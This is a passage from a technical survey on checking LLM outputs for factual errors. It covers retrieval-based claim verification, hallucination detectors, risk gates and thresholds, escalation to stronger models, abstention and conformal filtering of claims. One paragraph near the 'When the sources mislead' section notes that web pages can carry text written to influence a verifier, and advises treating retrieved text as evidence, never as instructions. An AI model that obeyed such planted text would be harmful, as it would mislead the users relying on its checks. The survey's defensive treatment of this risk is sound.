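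If the system checks the expedition date against the old obituary it gave the chatbot, the verdict is "supported", because the obituary also gives 1953. A check against the archive returns "contradicted" instead. The obituary check measures faithfulness, while the archive check measures factuality. A tool that summarises documents mainly needs faithfulness checks, and its verifier can often process the whole source text without any search. A chatbot that answers general questions needs factuality checks, which depend on the search and the quality of what it finds.

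When the evidence comes from a fixed collection of authoritative documents, such as a state's statutes, the system still has to search the collection but doesn't have to decide which websites to trust. Even then, as Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLAIMGATE*, "supported" means only that a retrieved rule agrees with the claim, and the claim may still be wrong in some circumstances.

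### What retrieval adds

CLAIMGATE is a prototype that listens to a conversation and checks what people say about the law during traffic stops. It searches the traffic laws of Florida and Texas and summaries of federal court rulings, and uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as its verifier. Forcha and colleagues tested it on 141 held-out legal claims they had written themselves, of which 66 were supported, 59 contradicted and 16 not covered by the rules. They defined a *serious error* as labeling a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported.

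| Rules given to the verifier | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.596 | 20 |
| Keyword search | 0.660 | 9 |
| Hybrid search | 0.780 | 10 |
| Dense search (the full system) | 0.801 | 5 |
| Search results with the correct rule forced in | 0.858 | 7 |

Every kind of retrieval at least halved the serious errors. Keyword search was the least accurate, probably because people rarely use the wording of a statute in conversation. The difference between hybrid and dense search is small enough to be due to chance.

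The full system got 28 claims wrong. It answered "not covered" for 23 claims that the rules do settle, and in 13 of these cases the search had missed the deciding rule. The other five were serious errors. In three of them, the verifier had the right rule but misjudged it. For example, it accepted that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. In the other two, it relied on the wrong rule, once because the search had missed the right one. Giving the verifier the correct rule fixed about eight claims overall but did not reduce the number of serious errors. Retrieval faults therefore mostly led to wrong "not covered" answers, while verifier faults caused most of the serious errors.

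The design of the verifier's prompt strongly affected the number of serious errors. When Forcha and colleagues asked the model directly for a verdict, accuracy was about the same, but there were 13 serious errors, mostly on negated claims with words like "can't" or "don't need". In the full system, the model restates the claim, quotes the deciding words of a rule and says whether the two match, and ordinary code turns the match into a verdict. Serious errors rose to 15 with 75-word fragments instead of longer extracts from each section of the law, because statutes often define their terms elsewhere in the section.

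These numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the full system's five serious errors runs from one to nine. But a second test on 148 allergy claims gave a similar result, with 20 serious errors without retrieval and five with it. Without retrieval, the model mostly erred by rejecting true but recent guidance, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies. A larger model would probably do better without retrieval, but it would have the same problem with guidance that changed after its training.

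Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two kinds of fault more directly by tracking the evidence for 293 claims through every step. They first used small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" even though they had a definite answer, and in 33 of these cases the verifier had received all the evidence it needed. The verifier abstained on 15 of those 33 claims and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but the system's fixed rules overturned those 18 verdicts.

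One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the verifier correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. This was still wrong, but much less harmful than approving the claim. On real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, such rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. A developer would have to decide whether the errors they prevent justify the loss in accuracy.

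With the same verifier, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages. None of their multi-round search methods recovered the loss. Improving the verifier is therefore the priority when evidence is easy to find, but search can matter at least as much in a large collection.

### SAFE and its successors

FActScore originally checked each biography against a single Wikipedia page, so it could miss evidence on other pages. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The fact is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. SAFE (2024) fixed this problem by searching Google, by default five times per claim, which is slow and expensive.

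Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, compares each claim with a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support it. They had three people with full internet access label 786 claims from biographies and compared the checkers with the majority label:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
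| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

A checker can agree with human labels on most claims and still miss most of the unsupported ones. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on sentences from long responses, using labels derived from human annotations. In one test, a basic version of the paper's system with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier was 79% accurate. It recognised 94.5% of supported sentences but only 16% of unsupported ones. These figures imply that about 80% of the sentences were supported, so approving every sentence would have been slightly more accurate.

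Giving the verifier more text made it miss more unsupported sentences. It recognised only 11% of them with twenty search results instead of ten, and only 9% with extracts from full web pages. ElementCheck picks out linked pairs of entities in a sentence, such as Molbech and Greenland, and judges each link separately. If a link remains undecided, it writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches again. This more targeted search raised the share of unsupported sentences recognised to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences recognised to 89%. In a thousand such sentences, ElementCheck would flag about 190, of which about 100 would be unsupported.

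Other checkers have similar trouble rejecting claims. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long responses with human labels. FIRE, a 2025 system, keeps searching until it can decide a claim. The paper's own checker, also called EAVer, is a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained to group claims about the same entity, search only when unsure, and reuse what it finds for the whole group. The older pipelines all used GPT-4.1.

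| Checker | Searches per response | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims marked as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.62 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 0.61 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 0.69 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.65 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 0.74 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 0.72 | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.8 without search had a higher macro F1 than all the older pipelines, which suggests that the strength of the verifier accounts for much of the difference between checkers. The comparison doesn't include Opus 4.8 with search, which might well have scored highest. Small gaps in the table mean little, because checkers were scored only on claims that closely matched the wording of a human-labelled claim, and the share of claims that did so varied between checkers. Even the best checker missed more than a third of the unsupported claims.

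Two verifiers can also give different results for the same claims and evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool against the comments it drew on. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a general language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The ranking of subject areas differed less between the two, and finance ranked worst under both.

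Human labels are an imperfect standard too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested an automated judge on just 30 examples. The judge agreed with people 93% of the time on whether cited sources supported a claim, but the people agreed with each other only 78% of the time.

### Weighing sources together

Most verifiers judge one claim at a time and have no explicit way to handle sources that disagree. FactReasoner, from IBM Research, instead builds a single probability model of all the claims in a response and all the passages retrieved for them. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and each passage starts with a high probability, such as 99%. A language model then estimates which passages entail or contradict which claims, and with what probability.

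Marinescu and colleagues give an example with one claim and two passages, which works just as well for Molbech. Suppose a museum website entails that her expedition set out in 1953, with probability 0.8, and the university archive contradicts it, with probability 0.9. If a passage is true, it shifts the claim's probability by the strength of the relationship. If it is false, it has no effect on the claim. The weights for the claim being true and false are

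$$w_{\text{true}} = 0.8 \times (0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.086$$

$$w_{\text{false}} = (0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8) \times 0.9 = 0.185$$

and the probability that the claim is true is $0.086/(0.086 + 0.185)$, or 0.32. In the researchers' example, adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59, even though the third passage has no bearing on the claim itself.

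A developer can also give an unreliable source a lower starting probability. If the museum website starts at 0.50 instead of 0.99, the claim's probability drops from 0.32 to 0.16.

On the human-labelled biographies, with Llama 3.1 70B, FactReasoner had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore and 0.64 for VeriScore. The improvement seems to come from checking each claim against more passages rather than from resolving conflicts between them. A version that compared each claim only with its own passages had an F1 of 0.71. Comparing every claim with the passages retrieved for all the others raised this to 0.83, and adding the relationships between passages did not change it, because most of those passages agreed with each other. The method might help more with disputed subjects, which this test did not cover.

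The method also takes far more model calls than an ordinary verifier, which needs 31 calls to check 31 claims. With three different passages for each claim, comparing every claim with every passage takes about 2,900 calls, and comparing the passages with each other adds about 8,600.

### Marking errors against a source text

Some detectors take a source text and a response and mark the words in the response that the source doesn't support, rather than checking claims. Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench to test whether such detectors work outside the data they were trained on. It has 6,461 examples from six existing human-labelled datasets and covers six tasks, including summarisation, translation and biographies. For questions and biographies that came without a source text, Huang and Lane added one that GPT-5 retrieved.

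The best detector had a span F1 of only 0.518, averaged over the six tasks. It was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset that also supplies 41% of the benchmark. It scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.835 on its summaries, but between 0.32 and 0.44 on every other dataset. GPT-5-mini, prompted without special training, was close behind at 0.498 and much more consistent. On the three tasks with no RAGTruth examples, it averaged 0.45, compared with 0.37 for the RAGTruth detector.

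One reason for the poor transfer is that detectors learn the error rate of their training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, so the detector trained on them flags too little elsewhere. Another detector, PsiloQA, flags too much because 96% of its training examples contained an error. A developer who trains a detector on deliberately corrupted responses could easily run into the same problem.

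Span F1 somewhat understates how well detectors work. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 75% of the spans that annotators had marked as wrong, often with different boundaries. GPT-5.4 reviewed the spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. Finding sentences with errors is easier, and GPT-5-mini's F1 on that task was 0.69.

The source can also be the output of a software tool, such as a flight database. *ToolHACE* distinguishes four kinds of error in responses based on tool results. The response can contradict the result, add something unsupported, omit something the user needed, or refer to an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a flight. An omission leaves no wrong words to mark, so a detector can only flag the whole response.

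On ToolHACE, a small model trained on the dataset had an average span F1 of about 0.79, compared with 0.66–0.68 for larger models given only instructions. The same small model scored 0.44 when trained on RAGTruth instead. All these scores overstate performance because they count only the flawed responses whose error type the detector had already identified correctly. Most of the errors are also artificial, and the training and test examples come from the same process. Both the trained model and the larger ones had the most trouble locating contradictions, such as a wrong date or price.

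### When the sources mislead

Even a perfect verifier will return a wrong verdict if its sources are wrong or irrelevant. Sources also go out of date, so an old page may support a claim that is no longer true or contradict a newer one that is correct. A system can reduce this risk by recording the date of each passage and including the relevant time in the query.

A search can also return a page about another person with the same name, or one about the right subject that doesn't address the claim. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) adapted FactReasoner to judge whether a particular risk applies to a particular use of AI. One test case, a model that forecasts house prices, was based on Zillow's closure of its home-buying division after inaccurate predictions. The search returned research on highly accurate models, and the system concluded that inaccuracy was not a risk. Pages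 that closely match a claim without confirming it are especially easy to misread. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922. A page that mentions both years could lead a verifier to accept either as the year of the prize.

Several sources can repeat one error. If a second website copies the museum's date for Molbech's expedition and FactReasoner treats the copy as independent evidence, the same calculation as before raises the probability of the wrong date from 0.32 to 0.64, although the copy adds no new evidence. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but it probably wouldn't remove a reworded copy. To prevent this, a system would have to trace where each page got its information, or at least avoid treating the number of pages that agree as a measure of reliability.

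Anyone can publish a deliberately false claim on the open web, where a search may find it, and a page can also contain text written to influence the verifier directly. Restricting the search to trusted collections reduces both risks but produces more "not enough evidence" verdicts. The system should also treat retrieved text as evidence, never as instructions. Pavlíček and colleagues apply a similar precaution to follow-up queries that a model proposes after processing retrieved passages. Their program checks each query for embedded instructions before running it.

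## Accepting, escalating or withholding a whole response

Checking 25 claims against retrieved evidence can take dozens of searches and model calls, and many responses don't need it. A gate can use a response-level score to *accept* a response, *escalate* it to a further check or a new attempt, or *abstain* by returning no answer, although the score can't identify which claim is wrong.

### Operating points

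Each threshold gives the gate a different *operating point*, a particular trade-off between workload, errors and unanswered requests. Suppose a system handles $n$ requests, and $y_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. If $V$ is the set of responses it sends to review and $A$ is the set it accepts, then

$$\text{review precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in V} y_i}{|V|} \qquad \text{accepted risk} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} y_i}{|A|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{n}$$

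Accepted risk means little without coverage, because a system can lower its accepted risk by answering only the easiest questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined accepted risk.

One way to set the threshold, as in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), is to compare the expected loss from accepting a response with the loss from escalating it. If a response has probability $p$ of being right, and an error is $R$ times as bad as an escalation, escalating is better when $R(1-p) > 1$. For example, if a wrong biography is 20 times as bad as an extra check, the system should escalate any response with a risk of error above 5%.

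This rule needs a calibrated score, and it assumes that the check always fixes the error. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. The checks were therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping seven bad plans outweighed the expense of running 100 checks and the loss of one good plan.

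### Why AUROC does not choose a threshold

AUROC is still the usual way to compare detectors, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, uses it as the primary measure. But a team that can review only 5% of responses needs to know how many errors are in the riskiest 5%. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, proved that AUROC averages performance over every possible review budget. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, and $r(m)$ is the share of wrong answers caught by reviewing the riskiest fraction $m$, then

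$$\int_0^1 r(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

Performance at an 80% review budget therefore counts as much as performance at 5%.

Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for answers to maths problems. One was the probability that the model assigned to "yes" when it judged its own answer, and the other came from a probe on its activations. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the self-judgment had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance. But at a 5% review budget, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the self-judgment only 31%. The risk among the unreviewed answers is

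$$\text{accepted risk} = \pi\,\frac{1-r(m)}{1-m}$$

With 8.1% of all answers wrong, this comes to 5.1% for the probe and 5.9% for the self-judgment.

Scores can also differ greatly in how many answers they let a system accept. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that, with the error rate limited to 10%, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer only 0.9% of science questions when the score was based on average token probability, but 46.3% when it was based on the model's verification of its own answers.

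A threshold chosen on labelled examples can let through too many errors on new questions if the developer picks the loosest one at which the error rate among accepted examples is within the target. As the threshold loosens, each additional right answer lowers the observed error rate and each wrong one raises it, so a developer who tries every threshold may pick one that met the target by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which an earlier rule of this kind exceeds its target error rate on new questions. Their method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and limits how far the system can loosen it.

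### RAGScope

A gate can be very cheap when the system has a source text to compare with the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, built one that uses no language model. Its simplest feature is the share of words in the answer, apart from common function words, that do not appear in the source. If $T(a)$ and $T(c)$ are the sets of words in the answer and the source, this is

$$1 - \frac{|T(a) \cap T(c)|}{|T(a)|}$$

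Other features include the share of the answer's numbers that appear in the source and the longest sequence of words found in both. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the features into one risk score. If the Molbech biography gave 1953 and the source contained only 1951, the unmatched number would raise the score. But if the source also mentioned that her field guide came out in 1953, the gate would find a match and could miss the error.

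Liu and colleagues tested the gate on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, counting an answer as unfaithful if annotators had marked any unsupported span in it. The AUROC was 0.798. These are the results for all the answers and for each task, where data-to-text means writing prose from structured data:

| Task | AUROC | Unfaithful overall | Unfaithful among riskiest 10% | Unfaithful among safest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
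| All three | 0.798 | 34.9% | 74.8% | 14.1% |
| Questions | 0.771 | 17.8% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Summaries | 0.682 | 22.7% | 45.6% | 13.6% |
| Data-to-text | 0.663 | 64.3% | 84.4% | 53.6% |

A team that reviewed the 10% of answers scored riskiest would examine 270 answers and find about 202 unfaithful ones. If it also accepted the half scored safest, about 190 unfaithful answers would reach users. About half of the remaining 1,080 answers (550) would be unfaithful, so the gate would be almost no help in deciding what to do with any one of them.

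The AUROC for all the answers is higher than for any single task, partly because the gate can separate data-to-text answers, which are often unfaithful, from the rest. If the gate accepted only the half of data-to-text answers that it scored safest, most of them would still be unfaithful. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a misleading average, in which a model is right 99% of the time overall but wrong on every question about a particular drug interaction. A system that handles several kinds of request therefore needs a separate threshold, or at least a separate error estimate, for each.

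The gate took 6.22 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor. An entailment model took 146 milliseconds with an AUROC of 0.560, and HHEM, a hallucination detector from Vectara, took 223 milliseconds with an AUROC of 0.655. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both models because the entailment model received only three sentences of the source and HHEM received a shortened version. Most of the gate's accuracy comes from word overlap. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that the answer and source share in the same order, had an AUROC of 0.792 by itself.

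### When the data change

A gate trained on one kind of data can fail on another. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler version of their gate on HaluBench, which has 14,900 examples from six sources in areas such as finance and medicine. With all six sources in the training data, the AUROC was 0.879. When they trained on five sources and tested on the sixth, the average AUROC was 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. When the sixth source was RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.218, so the gate usually ranked faithful answers as riskier than unfaithful ones.

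Part of this fall comes from how the two figures are calculated. The share of answer words missing from the source text requires no training, so a change of training data can't affect it, yet its AUROC also fell, from 0.761 over all examples pooled to 0.644 averaged over the six sources. The trained gate's AUROC fell much more, probably because the gate had learned links between answer format and errors that did not hold elsewhere.

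Labelled examples from the new source helped only modestly. A gate trained on 25 of them did no better than the untrained score. With 100, its average AUROC was 0.675, which is 0.03 above the untrained score, and with 200 it was 0.685. A developer without labels from the new source is therefore better off using simple word overlap than a gate trained on data from elsewhere.

Gulati and Wunder's probes also did worse on new data. Their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower when they were trained on one maths dataset and tested on another than when they were trained and tested on the same one. The model's own judgment, which needs no training, did better than the transferred probe in five of six comparisons. The experiments on the two datasets also used different numerical precision and answer-length limits, so the change of questions may not explain the whole drop.

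When a gate ranks responses badly, withholding some of them can raise the error rate among those it accepts. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) shows that this happens whenever the gate withholds a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. If the gate withholds 6 wrong answers and 40 right ones, 14 of the remaining 54 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 20% to 26%.

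A team that reviews only high-risk responses won't notice this, because it never learns how many accepted responses were wrong. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample of outputs even when the error rate seems low, and re-estimating reliability after any change to the model or its inputs.

### BalanceRAG

Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, combined acceptance, retrieval and abstention in one system with a statistical guarantee. For each question, the system follows these steps:

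1. The model answers without retrieval, and the system calculates the answer's uncertainty, $u_1$. If $u_1 \le t_1$, it returns the answer.
2. Otherwise, it retrieves four passages, has the model answer again with them, and calculates the new answer's uncertainty, $u_2$. If $u_2 \le t_2$, it returns the new answer.
3. Otherwise, it abstains.

The two thresholds interact, because a stricter $t_1$ sends more easy questions to retrieval and changes the mix of answers that $t_2$ filters. Jia and colleagues therefore test pairs of thresholds. Calibrating $t_1$ first and then $t_2$ would require each stage to meet the target error rate separately, even if the whole system could meet it with looser thresholds.

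For each pair, they count the number of labelled questions that the system would accept, $M$, and the number of those answers that are wrong, $K$. If the target error rate is $\alpha$, they calculate how likely it would be to get $K$ or fewer errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p = P(\text{Bin}(M, \alpha) \le K)$$

where Bin is the binomial distribution. With a 10% target, 8 errors in 100 accepted answers give a $p$ of 0.32, which is weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%. The same error rate over 1,000 answers gives a $p$ of about 0.02.

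Testing hundreds of pairs creates many chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck. If the developer allows a total failure probability $\delta$ of 0.1, the simplest correction is to divide it equally. With 400 pairs, each would need a $p$ of at most 0.00025, which would rule out many safe pairs. BalanceRAG instead gives all of $\delta$ to one promising pair, which it finds using a separate 40% of the calibration data. If that pair passes, its allowance moves to two neighbours, one with a looser $t_1$ and one with a looser $t_2$. Testing continues outwards until no remaining pair passes, and the system uses whichever passing pair accepts the most questions. The chosen thresholds satisfy

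$$P\big(R(t_1, t_2) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $R$ is the true error rate among accepted answers. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, at least 90% of possible calibration sets would lead to thresholds with a true accepted risk of 10% or less. This is a guarantee about the average accepted answer, so the error rate in one subject area could be much higher. It also assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from the same distribution as future questions, and the developer may have to recalibrate after changing the model or the document collection.

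The guarantee also applies only to the definition of a correct answer used to calibrate it. Jia and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens and normally counted one as correct if a model rated it similar enough to a reference answer. By that standard, retrieval lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 20% to 15%. When a language model judged correctness instead, retrieval raised the error rate from 13% to 27%.

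BalanceRAG worked best where the model could often answer without retrieval. With Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA and an 11% error target, it returned 1,643 correct answers, compared with 1,390 for always retrieving, 1,028 for calibrating one stage at a time, and 988 for never retrieving. All four methods kept the observed error rate below 10%. On SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, where retrieval helped this model more, always retrieving returned slightly more correct answers than BalanceRAG.

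A developer can also set a limit on retrieval. With Qwen2.5 7B and a 15% error target, a 20% limit cut the share of questions answered with retrieval from 36% to 17%, and correct answers fell only from 2,738 to 2,692. But the limit appears not to count some retrieval calls. With Llama 3.2 3B and a 30% limit, the system accepted the model's first answer to 49% of questions, so it must have used retrieval for the other 51%. Only 25% of questions ended with an accepted retrieval-based answer, and the limit seems to apply to this share.

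The reported savings also exclude the computation needed to measure uncertainty. The default score is semantic entropy over 20 sampled answers, and computing it could cancel much of the benefit of skipping one retrieval.

BalanceRAG controls the error rate among accepted short answers, but not among the claims in a long response. If a long response counted as wrong whenever it contained any error, a 10% target might force the system to abstain on most long responses, because so many would contain one. A looser definition of a wrong response would let false claims through. Controlling the error rate among claims therefore requires a different guarantee, which applies to the claims that remain after filtering.

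### Sampling again or using a stronger model

The best fallback depends on why the first response was wrong:

| Fallback | What it can fix | What it can't fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling again | Errors that vary between attempts | Errors the model repeats | Several more answers |
| Stronger model | Gaps in the first model's knowledge or reasoning | Errors both models make | A second, more expensive answer |
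| Retrieval and a new answer | Missing or outdated facts | Facts the search doesn't find | Searches and longer prompts |
| Human review | Errors the reviewer can identify | Errors the reviewer overlooks | Staff time and delay |
| Abstention | Nothing, but it withholds the error | The user's lack of an answer | Lost correct answers |

Gulati and Wunder tested resampling by taking a majority vote over five new answers to each maths problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%. The vote corrected 120 wrong answers but replaced 28 right ones with wrong ones. Resampling only the 120 problems it corrected would have raised accuracy to 91.7% with less than a tenth of the extra sampling. No real gate can identify them all in advance, because a high risk score doesn't show that another attempt will succeed. Resampling the 10% of problems chosen by the probe raised accuracy by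 about 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 for a random 10%.

Voting is less promising for errors that the model repeats, because the repeated error will usually win the vote. Longer reasoning has a similar limit, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), although that study predates the current models.

A stronger model may have the missing knowledge. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested *cascades*, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over when confidence is low. Across five benchmarks, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model on the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points.

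A good risk score for the first model doesn't guarantee a useful cascade, because the questions it escalates may also be hard for the second. Suppose the models have accuracies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the first model's confidence has an AUROC of $A_1$ for predicting its own correctness and $A_2$ for predicting the second model's. Averaged over all escalation rates, Bouchard's formula for the gain in accuracy over escalating at random is

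$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the two models have accuracies of 70% and 85% and $A_1$ is 0.8, the gain is 6.3 points when the confidence score is unrelated to the second model's errors ($A_2 = 0.5$) and 3.1 points when $A_2$ is 0.75.

A calibrated score that can't separate right answers from wrong ones saves little money. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and a strong one that is right 99% of the time. To reach 98% without knowing which questions the cheap model will get wrong, a system would have to send about 89% of all questions to the strong model. Even if the strong model costs 25 times as much, this costs only about 11% less than sending it every question.

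Savings can be large when the score is useful. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), cascades for grading student work cut costs by 49–81% and median waiting time by 61–82% compared with always using the larger model. But a user whose request is escalated has to wait for both models (*Cluster, Route, Escalate*, 2026).

### RASER and the cost of retrieving again

When a first search fails, a system can search again, but this may not help. Li, Yan and Käfer (2026), in *RASER*, studied questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the spouse of *Young Man Luther*'s author?" The first search found pages about Luther's family, and the model answered "I don't know". One fallback, PRUNE, asks the model to suggest missing links, such as the author Erik Erikson, and searches for each. Another, IRCoT, repeats the search up to three times, adding a new fact to the query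 each time.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 53% of its first answers right. Deeper retrieval clearly improved 14% of the answers, and no method fixed another 14%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 27% were right at first, 38% improved, and 27% remained wrong whatever the system tried. Even with a perfect error detector, escalating every wrong answer would waste money on questions the system can't fix.

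Li and colleagues therefore trained a gate, RASER, to predict whether more retrieval would help. It uses six features of the first attempt, including the length of the answer and how closely the retrieved passages match the question, and makes no extra language model calls. The simpler version runs PRUNE if the predicted chance of improvement is at least 20%. The other version chooses the route $r$ with the highest value of

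$$\hat{f}_r - \lambda c_r$$

Here $\hat{f}_r$ is the predicted F1, which in this case measures word overlap with the reference answer, $c_r$ is the route's average cost in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token in F1 points. These are the values for the question about *Young Man Luther*, with $\lambda = 0.0001$:

| Route | Predicted F1 | Tokens | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | −0.04 | 1,222 | −0.16 |
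| PRUNE | 0.33 | 3,819 | −0.05 |
| IRCoT | 0.36 | 4,315 | −0.07 |

The system chose PRUNE and returned the right answer, Joan Erikson. IRCoT's predicted F1 was slightly higher, but not by enough to justify its extra tokens.

On MuSiQue, a difficult set of such questions, GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.488 with one search and about 1,500 tokens per question. Always using PRUNE raised this to 0.528 with 4,800 tokens, while the simpler RASER gate reached 0.502 with 2,100. The gate achieved about a third of the improvement with less than a fifth of the extra tokens.

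RASER can also fail to escalate when escalation would help. For Mistral Small on another dataset, always using IRCoT raised F1 from 0.450 to 0.658. The version of RASER that could choose IRCoT scored 0.451, and its token use shows that it almost never escalated.

### Human review and abstention

Samani and Atkeson recommend handing a decision to a person when the expected improvement outweighs the cost and delay. Reviewing a long response can be expensive because a response-level score doesn't indicate which claims may be wrong. If each of the 270 responses in RAGScope's riskiest 10% contained 25 claims, reviewers might have to check 6,750 claims.

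Abstention is cheaper, but it gives up correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* measures the trade-off by giving each right answer $1-\tau$ points, deducting $\tau$ points for each wrong one and giving nothing for abstaining. The average score per question is

$$U = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{accepted risk} - \tau)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.8, the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one. A system with 90% coverage and 15% accepted risk would score 0.045, while one with 60% coverage and 10% risk would score 0.060. The more cautious system scores higher even though it returns fewer correct answers. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the first system would score 0.315 and the second 0.240.

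A system can't rely on the model to decide when to abstain. *EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which even strong reasoning models often answered questions they should have declined. An external gate can withhold those answers, but it suits short answers better than biographies, because most of the claims in a withheld biography may be true.

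## Removing, softening or correcting individual claims

Once a system has traced the error in the Molbech biography to claim 7, it can change just the words about the date instead of withholding the whole text. It has four ways to do so:

| Action | Resulting text | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | She led an expedition to Greenland. | A reason to doubt the date |
| Soften | She led an expedition to Greenland in the 1950s. | Confidence in the vaguer claim |
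| Correct | She led an expedition to Greenland that set out in 1951. | A source with the right date |
| Warn | She led an expedition to Greenland that set out in 1953. (A university archive gives June 1951.) | A reader who will use the note |

A system can correct a claim only when the evidence both contradicts it and supplies the right answer. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", or if the system has only a low confidence score and no search results, it has to delete the claim, soften it or add a warning.

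### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Deleting low-scoring claims raises the share of true ones, but the developer still has to choose a threshold. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed *conformal factuality*, which chooses the threshold so that a set share of filtered responses, such as 90%, contain no false claims at all. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantees hold however poor the scores are. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, describe it, the procedure has four steps:

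1. Collect $n$ responses to typical prompts, split them into claims, label each claim true or false, and give each one a confidence score.
2. For each response $i$, find the lowest threshold $t_i$ above which every claim is true. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none.
3. Sort these $n$ values and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the share of flawed responses the developer will tolerate.
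4. In each new response, keep only the claims that score above this threshold.

A new response has its own safe threshold, $t_{n+1}$, which the system can't calculate because it has no labels for the claims. Filtering removes every false claim if $t_{n+1}$ is no higher than the chosen threshold. If the new response comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, $t_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore $k/(n+1)$, or more if there are ties, so

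$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

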